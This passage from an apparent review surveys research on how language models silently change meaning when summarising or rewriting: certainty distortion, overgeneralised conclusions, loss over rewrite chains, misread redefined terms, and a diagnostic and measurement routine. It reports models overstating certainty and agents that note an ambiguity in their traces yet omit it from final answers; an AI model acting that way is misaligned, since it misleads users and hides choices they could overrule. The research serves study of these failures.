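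Readers from outside a field seem to like simplified versions, which makes lost precision harder to catch. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) showed readers from other technical fields summaries of computer-science papers alongside versions simplified by GPT-4o mini. The readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. But one original reported an F1 score of 86.6%, which combines precision and recall, and the model changed this to "an accuracy of 86.6%". In another, the researchers had proposed several definitions of a correct translation because the notion was "not intuitively clear". The model wrote that correctness "is not easy to understand", which turned a missing definition into a difficult idea. Im and Färber warn that plain paraphrases of terms such as "latent variables" can lose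 precision, but they don't count how often this happens.

*Sci2Pol* (2025) evaluates models that turn scientific papers into policy briefs. In one example, a brief by DeepSeek-V3 on cutting emissions from buildings and transport left jargon and acronyms unexplained, while an expert's brief described the same methods in plain words. A policymaker has to guess what unexplained terms mean, but the example is about readability and doesn't show what anyone guessed.

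### Changes in certainty

The most careful measurements so far concern certainty distortion, a change in how confidently a text states a claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define it by comparing a source with its rewrite. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero.

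Because c can't be read directly from a text, Belem and colleagues estimated the difference with a judge model, a language model that assesses other models' output. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received each pair of texts without being told which was the original, and rated which was more certain on a five-point scale that included "no clear difference". It judged every pair twice, in opposite orders. If it chose a different text each time, the pair counted as a tie.

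Five models each paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which contained a marker of uncertainty such as "suggests". The models also rewrote the scientific findings as news for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in simple language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
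|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In one case, a radiologist listed a chronic lung disease as one of several possible explanations for an X-ray finding, and Qwen3 gave it as the explanation.

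The high rates for news partly reflect the genre, since reporters like phrases such as "scientists have discovered". But genre probably isn't the whole cause, because the same judge found a change of certainty in only 23.9% of human-written news texts about the same findings. This comparison is rough, since the human writers worked under different conditions.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences. On radiology, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

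Most of these models are small, so Belem and colleagues ran larger ones on two of the tasks. When rewriting news, GPT-5.4 changed the level of certainty in 46.1% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 55.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5%. On radiology paraphrases, the rates were 19.0%, 27.4% and 18.6%, respectively. On news, larger models changed certainty less often than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but not in the GPT family. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites, which means it lowered certainty in about 31%, so checking them only for exaggeration would miss about two-thirds of the distortions.

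All these percentages look more exact than the judgments behind them. When 129 people rated 240 pairs, their agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Ratings from the judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the model is at least as good a judge as one person. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) found that judge models also become more lenient when the prose around a changed sentence is new. Slight and drastic changes also count equally toward the rate.

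Claims changed certainty less often when models rewrote whole documents. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts and in 2% to 5% of the claims in the radiology reports. In the abstracts, it increased at least three times as often as it decreased. To measure changes in whole documents, the judge first had to find each claim in the rewritten text, a step that Belem and colleagues have not yet validated against human ratings.

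A rewrite can change the certainty of a claim and the meaning of its terms independently. "The method may improve alignment" and "the method improves alignment" differ in certainty, but the kind of alignment is unspecified in both. A rewrite could also keep every "may" in a paper on instruction-following and still lead readers to think the paper is about preventing an AI takeover.

### Asking models to keep the certainty

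Telling the model what to preserve can help. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt, one at a time: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the certainty of the original. With all three, the average rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of the scientific sentences, and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

Only the instruction about certainty balanced the errors. Without it, increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by about 1.4 to one in the paraphrases, and with it the two were about equal. Around four in ten rewrites still changed the certainty, though, so a reader who sees a single rewrite could still be misled.

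Making the models less random didn't help either. A language model usually picks each next word at random from the likely ones, but it can be set to always pick the most likely word, which researchers call greedy decoding. Greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making statements more certain. The experiment doesn't show why, but perhaps the confident phrasing is often the most likely one.

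### Conclusions that grow in a summary

Broadening is one form of silent sense change, and Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured something close to it in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three ways a conclusion can become more general.

Suppose a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 60% of its patients. A summary can leave out the 60%, so that the result seems to apply to patients as a whole. It can change "reduced" to "reduces", which extends the result beyond the people in the trial. Or it can turn the finding into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

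Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how many of the summaries had one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with a request to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The request for accuracy made three of these four models worse. This may be partly because it is vaguer than "keep the certainty of the original", but the two studies also used different models and measures. Their findings on randomness conflict too. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, while in the other study greedy decoding increased certainty distortion.

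The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full medical articles as in summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

Counting the present tense as a generalisation is debatable. Many careful writers summarise findings in the present tense, and few readers will take "the drug reduces pain" to mean that it always does. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements can be useful and are sometimes warranted. They use the original text only as a baseline. The newest models they tested date from March 2025.

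Some of these errors would also change the sense of a safety term. For example, a summary might turn "the classifier was robust to this attack" into "the classifier is robust", which changes the tense and drops a qualifier. But if a summary copied the paper's wording exactly, Peters and Chin-Yee would rightly record no overgeneralisation, even if the wording misled a regulator.

### Essays that models revised

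People also use assistants to polish their own writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

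They compared the revised essays using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar numbers. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

One of the grammar edits reversed a student's reasoning. The student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's version still concludes that America isn't ready, but the reason it gives is that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also drops the "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent and support this with examples.

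Embedding distance can't show how often models change meaning, because it also responds to wording and style. For instance, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in their general revisions, which can shift an essay's embedding without changing its argument. Embedding distance is even less useful for checking a single term. A faithful rewrite of "the classifier is robust" for a regulator would describe the attack and its result, and would probably be far from the original, while an exact copy would have a distance of zero even if the regulator understood "robust" differently.

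In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write a short essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 had the model write little or none of their text. The rest were heavy users, and the share of their essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than in the group without a model. For example, if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

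Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. Those with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues grouped the participants before analysing the results, which guards against choosing groups to suit the results but doesn't make the groups comparable. Comparing all 55 people in one randomly assigned group with all 45 in the other would keep the benefit of random assignment. Even then, the trial would provide little evidence about rewriting, because the participants started from a question and had no source text to preserve.

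### Repeated rewriting

A text may pass through several models before anyone reads it. One might summarise a paper, another shorten the summary, and a third adapt it for a minister. Small changes in meaning could accumulate over these steps.

When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round.

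Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed a message on 100 times. One message was an invented news story about library repairs with 26 trackable details. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived, and most of the loss came within 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one step, so about half were gone after one retelling.

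Certainty changed differently in an experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara, who wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. The versions scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps they had all ended up near 4.4, so the confident versions had become more cautious and the tentative ones more certain. The radiology result may fit this pattern, since half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they were hedged.

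Another experiment in the same study is more relevant to flags. The source text described three views of how organisations should handle personal data, each as something some people believe. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The models tended to replace "some argue" with a framework of principles or pillars, and only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged any trade-off. If an early summary notes that researchers disagree about what "alignment" should mean, later summaries may well drop the note.

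The chains exaggerate the danger because few real documents go through 100 models, and because the prompt told each model to share "the important parts", which can lead it to leave things out. There were also few texts, with only one news story and one text on personal data.

Small models can also lose facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate short English texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a lorry driver's fine for dropping a load of slabs turned into compensation for a small car that had hit a rock. Chains that used only French lost little. In the most complicated chains, with four other languages and two models, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Less randomness and stricter prompts slowed the decline. Rephrasing in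 English also reduced accuracy, though more steadily.

Stronger models make fewer such errors but still make them. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models with pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. After two edits, the best three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost 3% to 6% of the content. After 20 edits, they had lost about 25% on average. Laban and colleagues scored each document by its parts, such as the ingredients and quantities in a recipe. This scoring would detect a change from 200 grams of butter to 800, but not a word that stays the same and is understood differently by a new reader.

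### Recognising a fact and reporting it

The newest evidence suggests that better models won't necessarily tell users what they can recognise. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers to ensure that earlier work hadn't answered them. When asked to judge whether the questions had been studied, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% as unstudied. In ordinary answers to users, it plainly said that a question was unstudied only 8% of the time, and it tended to overstate what related papers had established.

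All six leading systems in the study had this kind of gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models that received identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps. But when Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, the models correctly reported it as studied in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

These figures concern whether a question is open, not what a word means, so they can't tell us how often models change a word's sense without saying so. They do show why asking a model to define "robust" is a poor test of its summaries. A model might explain every sense correctly when asked and still not flag the difference when summarizing for a regulator.

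### The measurements side by side

The rates in this table have different denominators, so averaging or ranking them would be meaningless.

| Study | What changed | Rate | Models | Relevance to silent sense change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Vocabulary and style of introductions | None for meaning | Five, from 2024 or earlier | Closest task, but no check that claims survived |
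| Im and Färber | Technical wording in simplified summaries | None for meaning | GPT-4o mini | Examples of lost precision that outside readers may miss |
| Belem and colleagues | Certainty | 12.5% to 75.3% of rewritten sentences in the main tests | Mostly small, with larger ones on two tasks | Certainty can change while sense stays the same, and the reverse |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Scope of conclusions | 24 to 93 of 100 medical summaries generalised in the tests above, against 20 of the abstracts | Ten, from March 2025 or earlier | Resembles broadening and dropped qualifiers |
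| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays | Overall content and style | No count of changed meanings | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku | Embedding distance doesn't measure what a term means |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, trial | Position taken in an essay | Neutral share 68.9% higher among heavy users | GPT-4o mini | Heavy users selected themselves, and there was no source text |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Details, certainty and attributed views | 34% of details left after 100 steps | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Hedges and attributions, which a flag needs, disappear early |
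| Mohamed and colleagues | Facts | About 5% of statements still accurate after ten rounds in the hardest chains | Three, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Factual errors, which a comparison with the source can catch |
| Laban and colleagues | Content of working documents | About 25% lost after 20 edits by the best three | 19, including GPT-5.4 | Covers strong models, but not the sense of words |
| Zyskind | Reporting that a question is open | Stated plainly in 8% of answers, recognised in 98% of cases | GPT-6 Astra, for these figures | A model may recognise a difference and not mention it |

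## Finding out why a model picks the wrong meaning

The assistant that misled the regulator about the robust classifier could have gone wrong in at least three ways. The user may have pasted in the paper's conclusion without the page that defines "robust". The definition may have been there, but other text that used the word more loosely outweighed it. Or the model may be able to explain the difference when asked but have left it out of the summary.

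The remedy depends on why the model picked the wrong meaning, even though the regulator reads the same sentence in each case. Adding the definition helps if it was missing, but may do nothing if the model already had the right meaning. Researchers have studied these causes separately by changing one part of the input and checking whether the answer changes.

### The definition is missing

A distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The distributor therefore doesn't have to report someone who uses a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, but a reader can't tell this from the reporting clause alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when given only the reporting clause and right when also given the definition.

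The example comes from Wu and Xiao (2026). *When Local Definitions Are Missing* tested models on thousands of four-option questions, with and without the local definition. Some questions came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and a cryptocurrency exchange's manual. Others used vocabularies that Wu and Xiao made up for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The made-up vocabularies allow the cleanest comparison because Wu and Xiao decided what kind of word each term would be before generating any text. The table gives the share of wrong answers on 456 of these questions when the models had no definition.

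| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Rarity can't explain this order, since invented words are the rarest. Unlike an invented word, a redefined word looks familiar, because it already appears in the training data with another meaning. Most safety terms are redefined words too. "Robust", "risk" and "bias", for example, are everyday words that some community has given a special sense. The error rates may not carry over to these terms, though, because the technical senses of "robust" appear many times in training data, while the trading desk's private meanings did not appear there at all.

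The models might also have failed because they are bad at following definitions. To check, Wu and Xiao used 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, so missing information seems to be the main problem for these two. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0%, so users can't assume that it will apply a definition they provide.

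Asking the same question again is a poor way to catch these errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions on the made-up vocabularies wrong. When Wu and Xiao drew ten more answers to each, with some randomness, all ten repeated the same wrong answer on 93 of the 229. A majority vote was still wrong on 142. Voting helped least with redefined words, where 65% of the original errors remained, compared with 43% for words used in their usual meaning.

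The model's confidence gave little warning of errors either. On redefined words, disagreement among the ten answers marked the wrong answer as more doubtful in 56% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The model's stated confidence did so in 46%, and guessing would do so in 50%. Checking with a second model may not help much, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed on 78% of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

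### Which definition fixes the error

Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's own definition of the term raised its accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. An explanation that another model had drafted from the source raised it to 95%. When DeepSeek first wrote its own explanation, knowing only the general subject, its accuracy was 71%, because this corrected 86 answers but made 79 others wrong.

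Part of the improvement from 70% to 97% could have come from clues in the wording, since the right option often shared words with the definition. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where this overlap didn't point to any one option. On these questions, the source definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%. So an instruction such as "define your terms before you start" could reduce accuracy if the model has to define them from memory.

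In contracts, the source definition fixed only about half the errors. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 questions wrong without it. With it, 163 of those answers became right, 157 stayed wrong, and 83 answers that had been right became wrong. (The sample contains a large share of hard questions. Wu and Xiao estimate an error rate of 13.2% without definitions across all 6,529 contract questions they scored.)

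One reason may be that definitions in contracts refer to other parts of the document. One question depended on an exhibit that had been blacked out of the contract. A model sorted the 157 remaining errors and attributed 53 to using the usual meaning instead of the definition, 39 to faulty questions and 35 to missing links to other information. Wu and Xiao don't treat these labels as established causes. The way the questions were written probably matters too. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original definition raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. The "about half" figure therefore describes one set of questions and isn't a reliable general rate for contracts.

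The answer keys are the study's weakest part, because a model drafted them. Two other models checked 20 questions from each of the four sources. Both supported the key for 18 of the 20 questions on made-up vocabularies, 13 on contracts, 5 on the cryptocurrency exchange and 3 on Reddit. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 of the 80 questions and found support for 10 keys. Another 14 questions were invalid or lacked enough evidence, and 3 were borderline. The checking models had disagreed on most of these 27, so the share of bad keys in the whole set is probably lower. Removing the 14 invalid or poorly supported questions did not change the count of 93 repeated errors. Still, the results on made-up vocabularies deserve the most trust, and Wu and Xiao call the Reddit and exchange results exploratory.

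The format also forced the models to choose an option. They couldn't ask what "Trademarks" meant, look it up or flag the term. The study therefore measures how often they misread a term, but not how often they would have warned a user.

Assistants that work with long documents may lack definitions quite often. Many of them search the document and pass only a few extracts to the model. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, those extracts included the relevant definition between 29% and 44% of the time. (How best to supply glossaries is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

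### Other text outweighs the definition

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) kept the definition in the prompt and changed the sentence after it. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 common words.

Their running example swaps "letter" and "mouse". The prompt says to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then asks the model to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___", and the researchers record the probability of each word. Averaged over all the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word, here "letter", from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word, here "mouse", from 18% to 2%, so the model could apply the definition when nothing interfered.

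Next, the researchers put one extra sentence between the instruction and the test. They didn't tell the model that this sentence had anything to do with the definition. The last two examples in the table are invented to match their design.

| Extra sentence | How it uses the words | Effect on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | Follows the new definition | Almost none |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | Calls the animal by its usual name | Reversed: "mouse" becomes the likelier word again |
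| "She put a stamp on the mouse" | Makes the opposite swap | Reversed |
| "The letter arrived on Monday" | Uses "letter" in its usual meaning | Weakened, but not reversed |

Without the instruction, these sentences had little effect. For example, putting "The letter eats crumbs" first made "mouse" only about 5 percentage points more likely in the sentence about the cat. The reversals therefore came from the combination of the definition and the sentence that followed it.

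Goworek and Dubossarsky repeated the experiment on 56 pairs with four other wordings of the instruction. When the instruction applied "for the rest of this conversation", a sentence making the opposite swap cut the instructed word's probability by 36 points and raised its rival's by 50. A sentence with the usual name cut the instructed word's probability by 28 points and raised its rival's by 34. The weakening effect in the table's last row looks less certain, since it was clear with only one of the four new wordings.

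A paper on AI could easily create the same conflict by defining "alignment" on page 2 as doing what users ask, then quoting other researchers who use the word for preventing an AI takeover. An assistant that reads both may follow the later usage. Wu and Xiao's experiment wouldn't detect this, because the definition is present the whole time. Detecting it requires a test that leaves the definition in place and removes the competing text.

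The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. The model is small and old by current standards, and swapping "letter" for "mouse" is much odder than using "robust" in a technical sense. The test also records which word the model produces, which Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge may differ from how it interprets the word. GPT-6 Astra's 99.8% on stated redefinitions suggests that stronger models keep to a definition better, but those questions didn't add a later sentence that suggested a different meaning.

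### The model recognises the ambiguity but doesn't mention it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question will do anything about it. They used 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people have sorted by whether they have more than one reading. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

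Ten models received every question twice. In one condition they had to answer it, and another model labelled each reply as an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or a mixture. In the other they had to judge whether the question was ambiguous. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Clarifying questions asked on ambiguous ones |
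|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

The models almost never asked what the user meant, even though most of them called most of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when asked to judge them. For some models, these answers are weak evidence that they recognized the ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could barely tell them apart. GPT-4.1 did better, with a gap of about 24 percentage points, but it still called half of the clear questions ambiguous. An assistant that relied on such judgments to decide when to flag ambiguity would often flag clear questions.

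Su and Cardie also ran both conditions with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking them fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't use them to look for several readings. That fits GPT-4o's results on the ambiguous questions, of which it recognised 62% with passages and 80% without. However, the passages also reduced its false alarms on clear questions from 62% to 36%, so overall it separated the two groups better. Nine of the ten models separated them better with passages, but most were also even less inclined to mention the ambiguity. This matters for rewriting, because an assistant that summarises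 a paper always works from a text.

If a model had listed the actress in each version of *Annie*, the judge's instructions would have counted the reply as a plain answer, even though it comes close to flagging the ambiguity. The models may therefore have disclosed some ambiguities that the study didn't count. The questions are also ambiguous mostly because they omit dates, places or names, and seldom because a term has several technical senses.

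Newer models do the same in data-science tasks. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 51 tasks that required building a model to predict one column of a table. The researchers renamed the right column, added a plausible decoy, and asked the agents to "predict value". Five agents, including ones based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs.

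An agent that tossed a coin would be wrong about half the time, so those rates aren't alarming in themselves. But the agents hardly ever told the user in their final answers that there had been a choice. Stoisser and colleagues compared these answers with the agents' traces, the records of their intermediate steps. Even when an agent acknowledged the ambiguity in its trace, at most 4% of final answers included a note that would have let the user overrule the choice. This is more direct evidence than Su and Cardie's, because it shows agents recognizing an ambiguity and not disclosing it within the same run.

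When the agents could ask one question first, the wrong choices fell from 63% to 24% for GPT-5.4 and from 39% to 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So many of the wrong choices came from missing information, which the agents could use once they had it. They were worse at judging when to ask. Prompts that encouraged questions led some agents to ask about tasks that were already clear, often about style.

### Does training reward direct answers?

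Su and Cardie blame training. They argue that if people rate confident answers as more helpful, models learn not to express uncertainty, but they don't test this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about false statements. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for "I don't know", where even a wild guess has a better expected score than a blank.

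*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) quantifies the incentive to guess with a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ (lambda) points. As with the flagging threshold, but with a benefit of 1 and a loss of λ, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is about 99% sure. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

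In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this slant in all five reward models they tested. Developers use reward models to score answers during training. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers but not to wrong ones, the reward models picked the correct answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for an older model to 30.6 for one of the newer ones. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually gave a higher score to the one without the added phrase, although admitting doubt would have been more honest.

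Other work shows that changing the reward changes the behaviour. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained without a penalty for declining answerable questions declined many more of them, and its accuracy on those questions fell sharply. Training can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, before and after training on preferences from another model's ratings. After training, it used "appears to be" and similar phrases about twice as often, and "seems to be" about four times as often.

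So rewards can make a model more or less willing to express doubt, and at least some widely used reward models penalise it. The link to silent sense change is still missing. Fein and colleagues didn't check whether chatbots pick up the bias from the reward models. A flag is also different from a hedge. "In this paper, 'robust' refers to small pixel changes" is a confident statement, and a reward model that dislikes "I'm not entirely sure" might have no objection to it. One could find out by giving reward models two versions of the same summary, one with the flag and one without. (Changing the rewards is a remedy for a later section.)

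### A diagnostic routine

These experiments suggest a short routine for finding the cause of a silent sense change. It starts with the exact text the assistant received. Each test should use a new conversation, because a model that has already written the summary may produce answers that justify it.

1. **Supply the definition.** Copy the source's own wording next to the passage and ask for the same rewrite. If the sense is now right and the original input had no definition, its absence was probably the cause. If the definition was already there, further up, then its position or the text around it is a likelier explanation. As a control, add an irrelevant definition of the same length, since any change to the prompt can alter the output.
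2. **Ask outright which sense is meant.** Give the model the original input and a list of senses, with "the text doesn't settle it" as one option. Then ask what the intended reader would take the word to mean. If both answers are right and the rewrite still had no flag, the model can recognise the difference but doesn't mention it. If only the first is right, the model may not have considered the reader at all.
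3. **Remove the surrounding context.** Keep the definition and the sentence to be rewritten, and delete everything else. If this corrects the sense, the other text was outweighing the definition. One can then put the paragraphs back one at a time to find the one responsible. If the sense stays wrong, the model may be bad at following definitions, or the definition may depend on something elsewhere in the document, like the exhibit in the contract.

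Suppose the user in the regulator's case pasted in only the paper's conclusion. Adding the sentence that defines robust accuracy makes the summary describe the attack, while adding the irrelevant definition changes nothing, so the user can stop there. If the model had instead picked the right sense from the list and predicted that a regulator would think of fog and new cameras, more source text probably wouldn't help. The user could then try instructing the model to mention such differences in meaning.

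"Is this term ambiguous?" is a bad question for the second test, because GPT-4o answered yes for 62% of clear questions. Even if the model is given a list of senses, the test should include some passages where the two communities mean the same thing, to measure how often the model finds a difference that isn't there.

Two causes can also occur together. An assistant may lack the paper's definition and also tend not to add flags. Supplying the definition then corrects how it reads the term, but its summary still uses "robust" without a flag. The second test is therefore worth repeating after the definition is supplied.

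Nobody has measured how often this routine finds the right cause. Running each test several times guards against a lucky answer, but the runs can agree on the wrong meaning, as DeepSeek's 93 repeated errors show. Someone still has to compare the result with the source.

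## Measuring silent changes in safety terms

A team with some source documents and experts from both communities could measure in six steps how often an assistant silently changes the meaning of safety terms.

1. Find terms whose senses differ between the source community and the reader community.
2. Sample real passages that use these terms, and add control passages in which both communities mean the same thing.
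3. Have members of both communities label the sense of each use. If the two labels differ, the use is a divergent occurrence.
4. Ask the assistant to rewrite each passage for a named reader.
5. Score each divergent occurrence as kept, changed with a flag, changed silently or dropped, and count the flags on the controls.
6. Correct the results for the scorer's mistakes.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, and their results show where such a test could go wrong.

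### Finding terms that change meaning between fields

A sense inventory supplies the first terms, but its writers may overlook others, especially everyday words that don't look technical. A program can search for these. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) analysed 12 million abstracts from 293 academic subfields to find words that a field uses in its own way.

The researchers began with word-sense induction, in which a program sorts the uses of a word into senses without consulting a dictionary. For each common word, they took 1,000 uses and had a language model suggest five substitutes for the word in each. They then linked substitutes suggested for the same use in a network, and an algorithm split the network into clusters, each representing one sense. For "bass", the substitutes for the fish rarely appear alongside those for the instrument, so they form separate clusters.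 The program assigns every remaining use of the word to the cluster that overlaps most with the substitutes for that use.

The next stage measures how closely a sense is tied to a field, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For a sense t<sub>i</sub> and a field f, the score is

S<sub>f</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>) = log( P(t<sub>i</sub> | f) / P(t<sub>i</sub>) ) / ( −log P(t<sub>i</sub>, f) ).

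P(t<sub>i</sub> | f) is the share of the field's words that are this word used in this sense, and P(t<sub>i</sub>) is the same share for the whole collection. P(t<sub>i</sub>, f) is the probability that a word picked at random from the whole collection has this sense and comes from this field. A score of 0 means that the field uses the sense as often as everyone else does. The maximum is 1, but real scores are far lower. When Lucy and colleagues applied the same formula to whole words, "antidumping" scored 0.396 in international trade.

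Suppose a subfield supplies 1% of all the text, and one sense of "robust" makes up 1 in 10,000 words there and 1 in 100,000 overall. The ratio in the numerator is then 10, and uses of that sense within the subfield make up one word in a million of the whole collection. With base-10 logarithms, the score is 1/6, or about 0.17. If "robust" in all its senses makes up 2 in 10,000 words in the subfield and 1 in 10,000 overall, the word as a whole scores only 0.05.

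Lucy and colleagues treat a sense as specific to a field if it scores above 0.1 and higher than the word as a whole. In this example, a search for unusual senses would find "robust", which a search for unusual words would miss. In their real data, "bias" had distinct senses scoring above 0.2 in four fields, where the model's top substitutes for it were "skew" (statistics), "charge" (optoelectronics), "preference" (cognitive psychology) and "error" (climatology).

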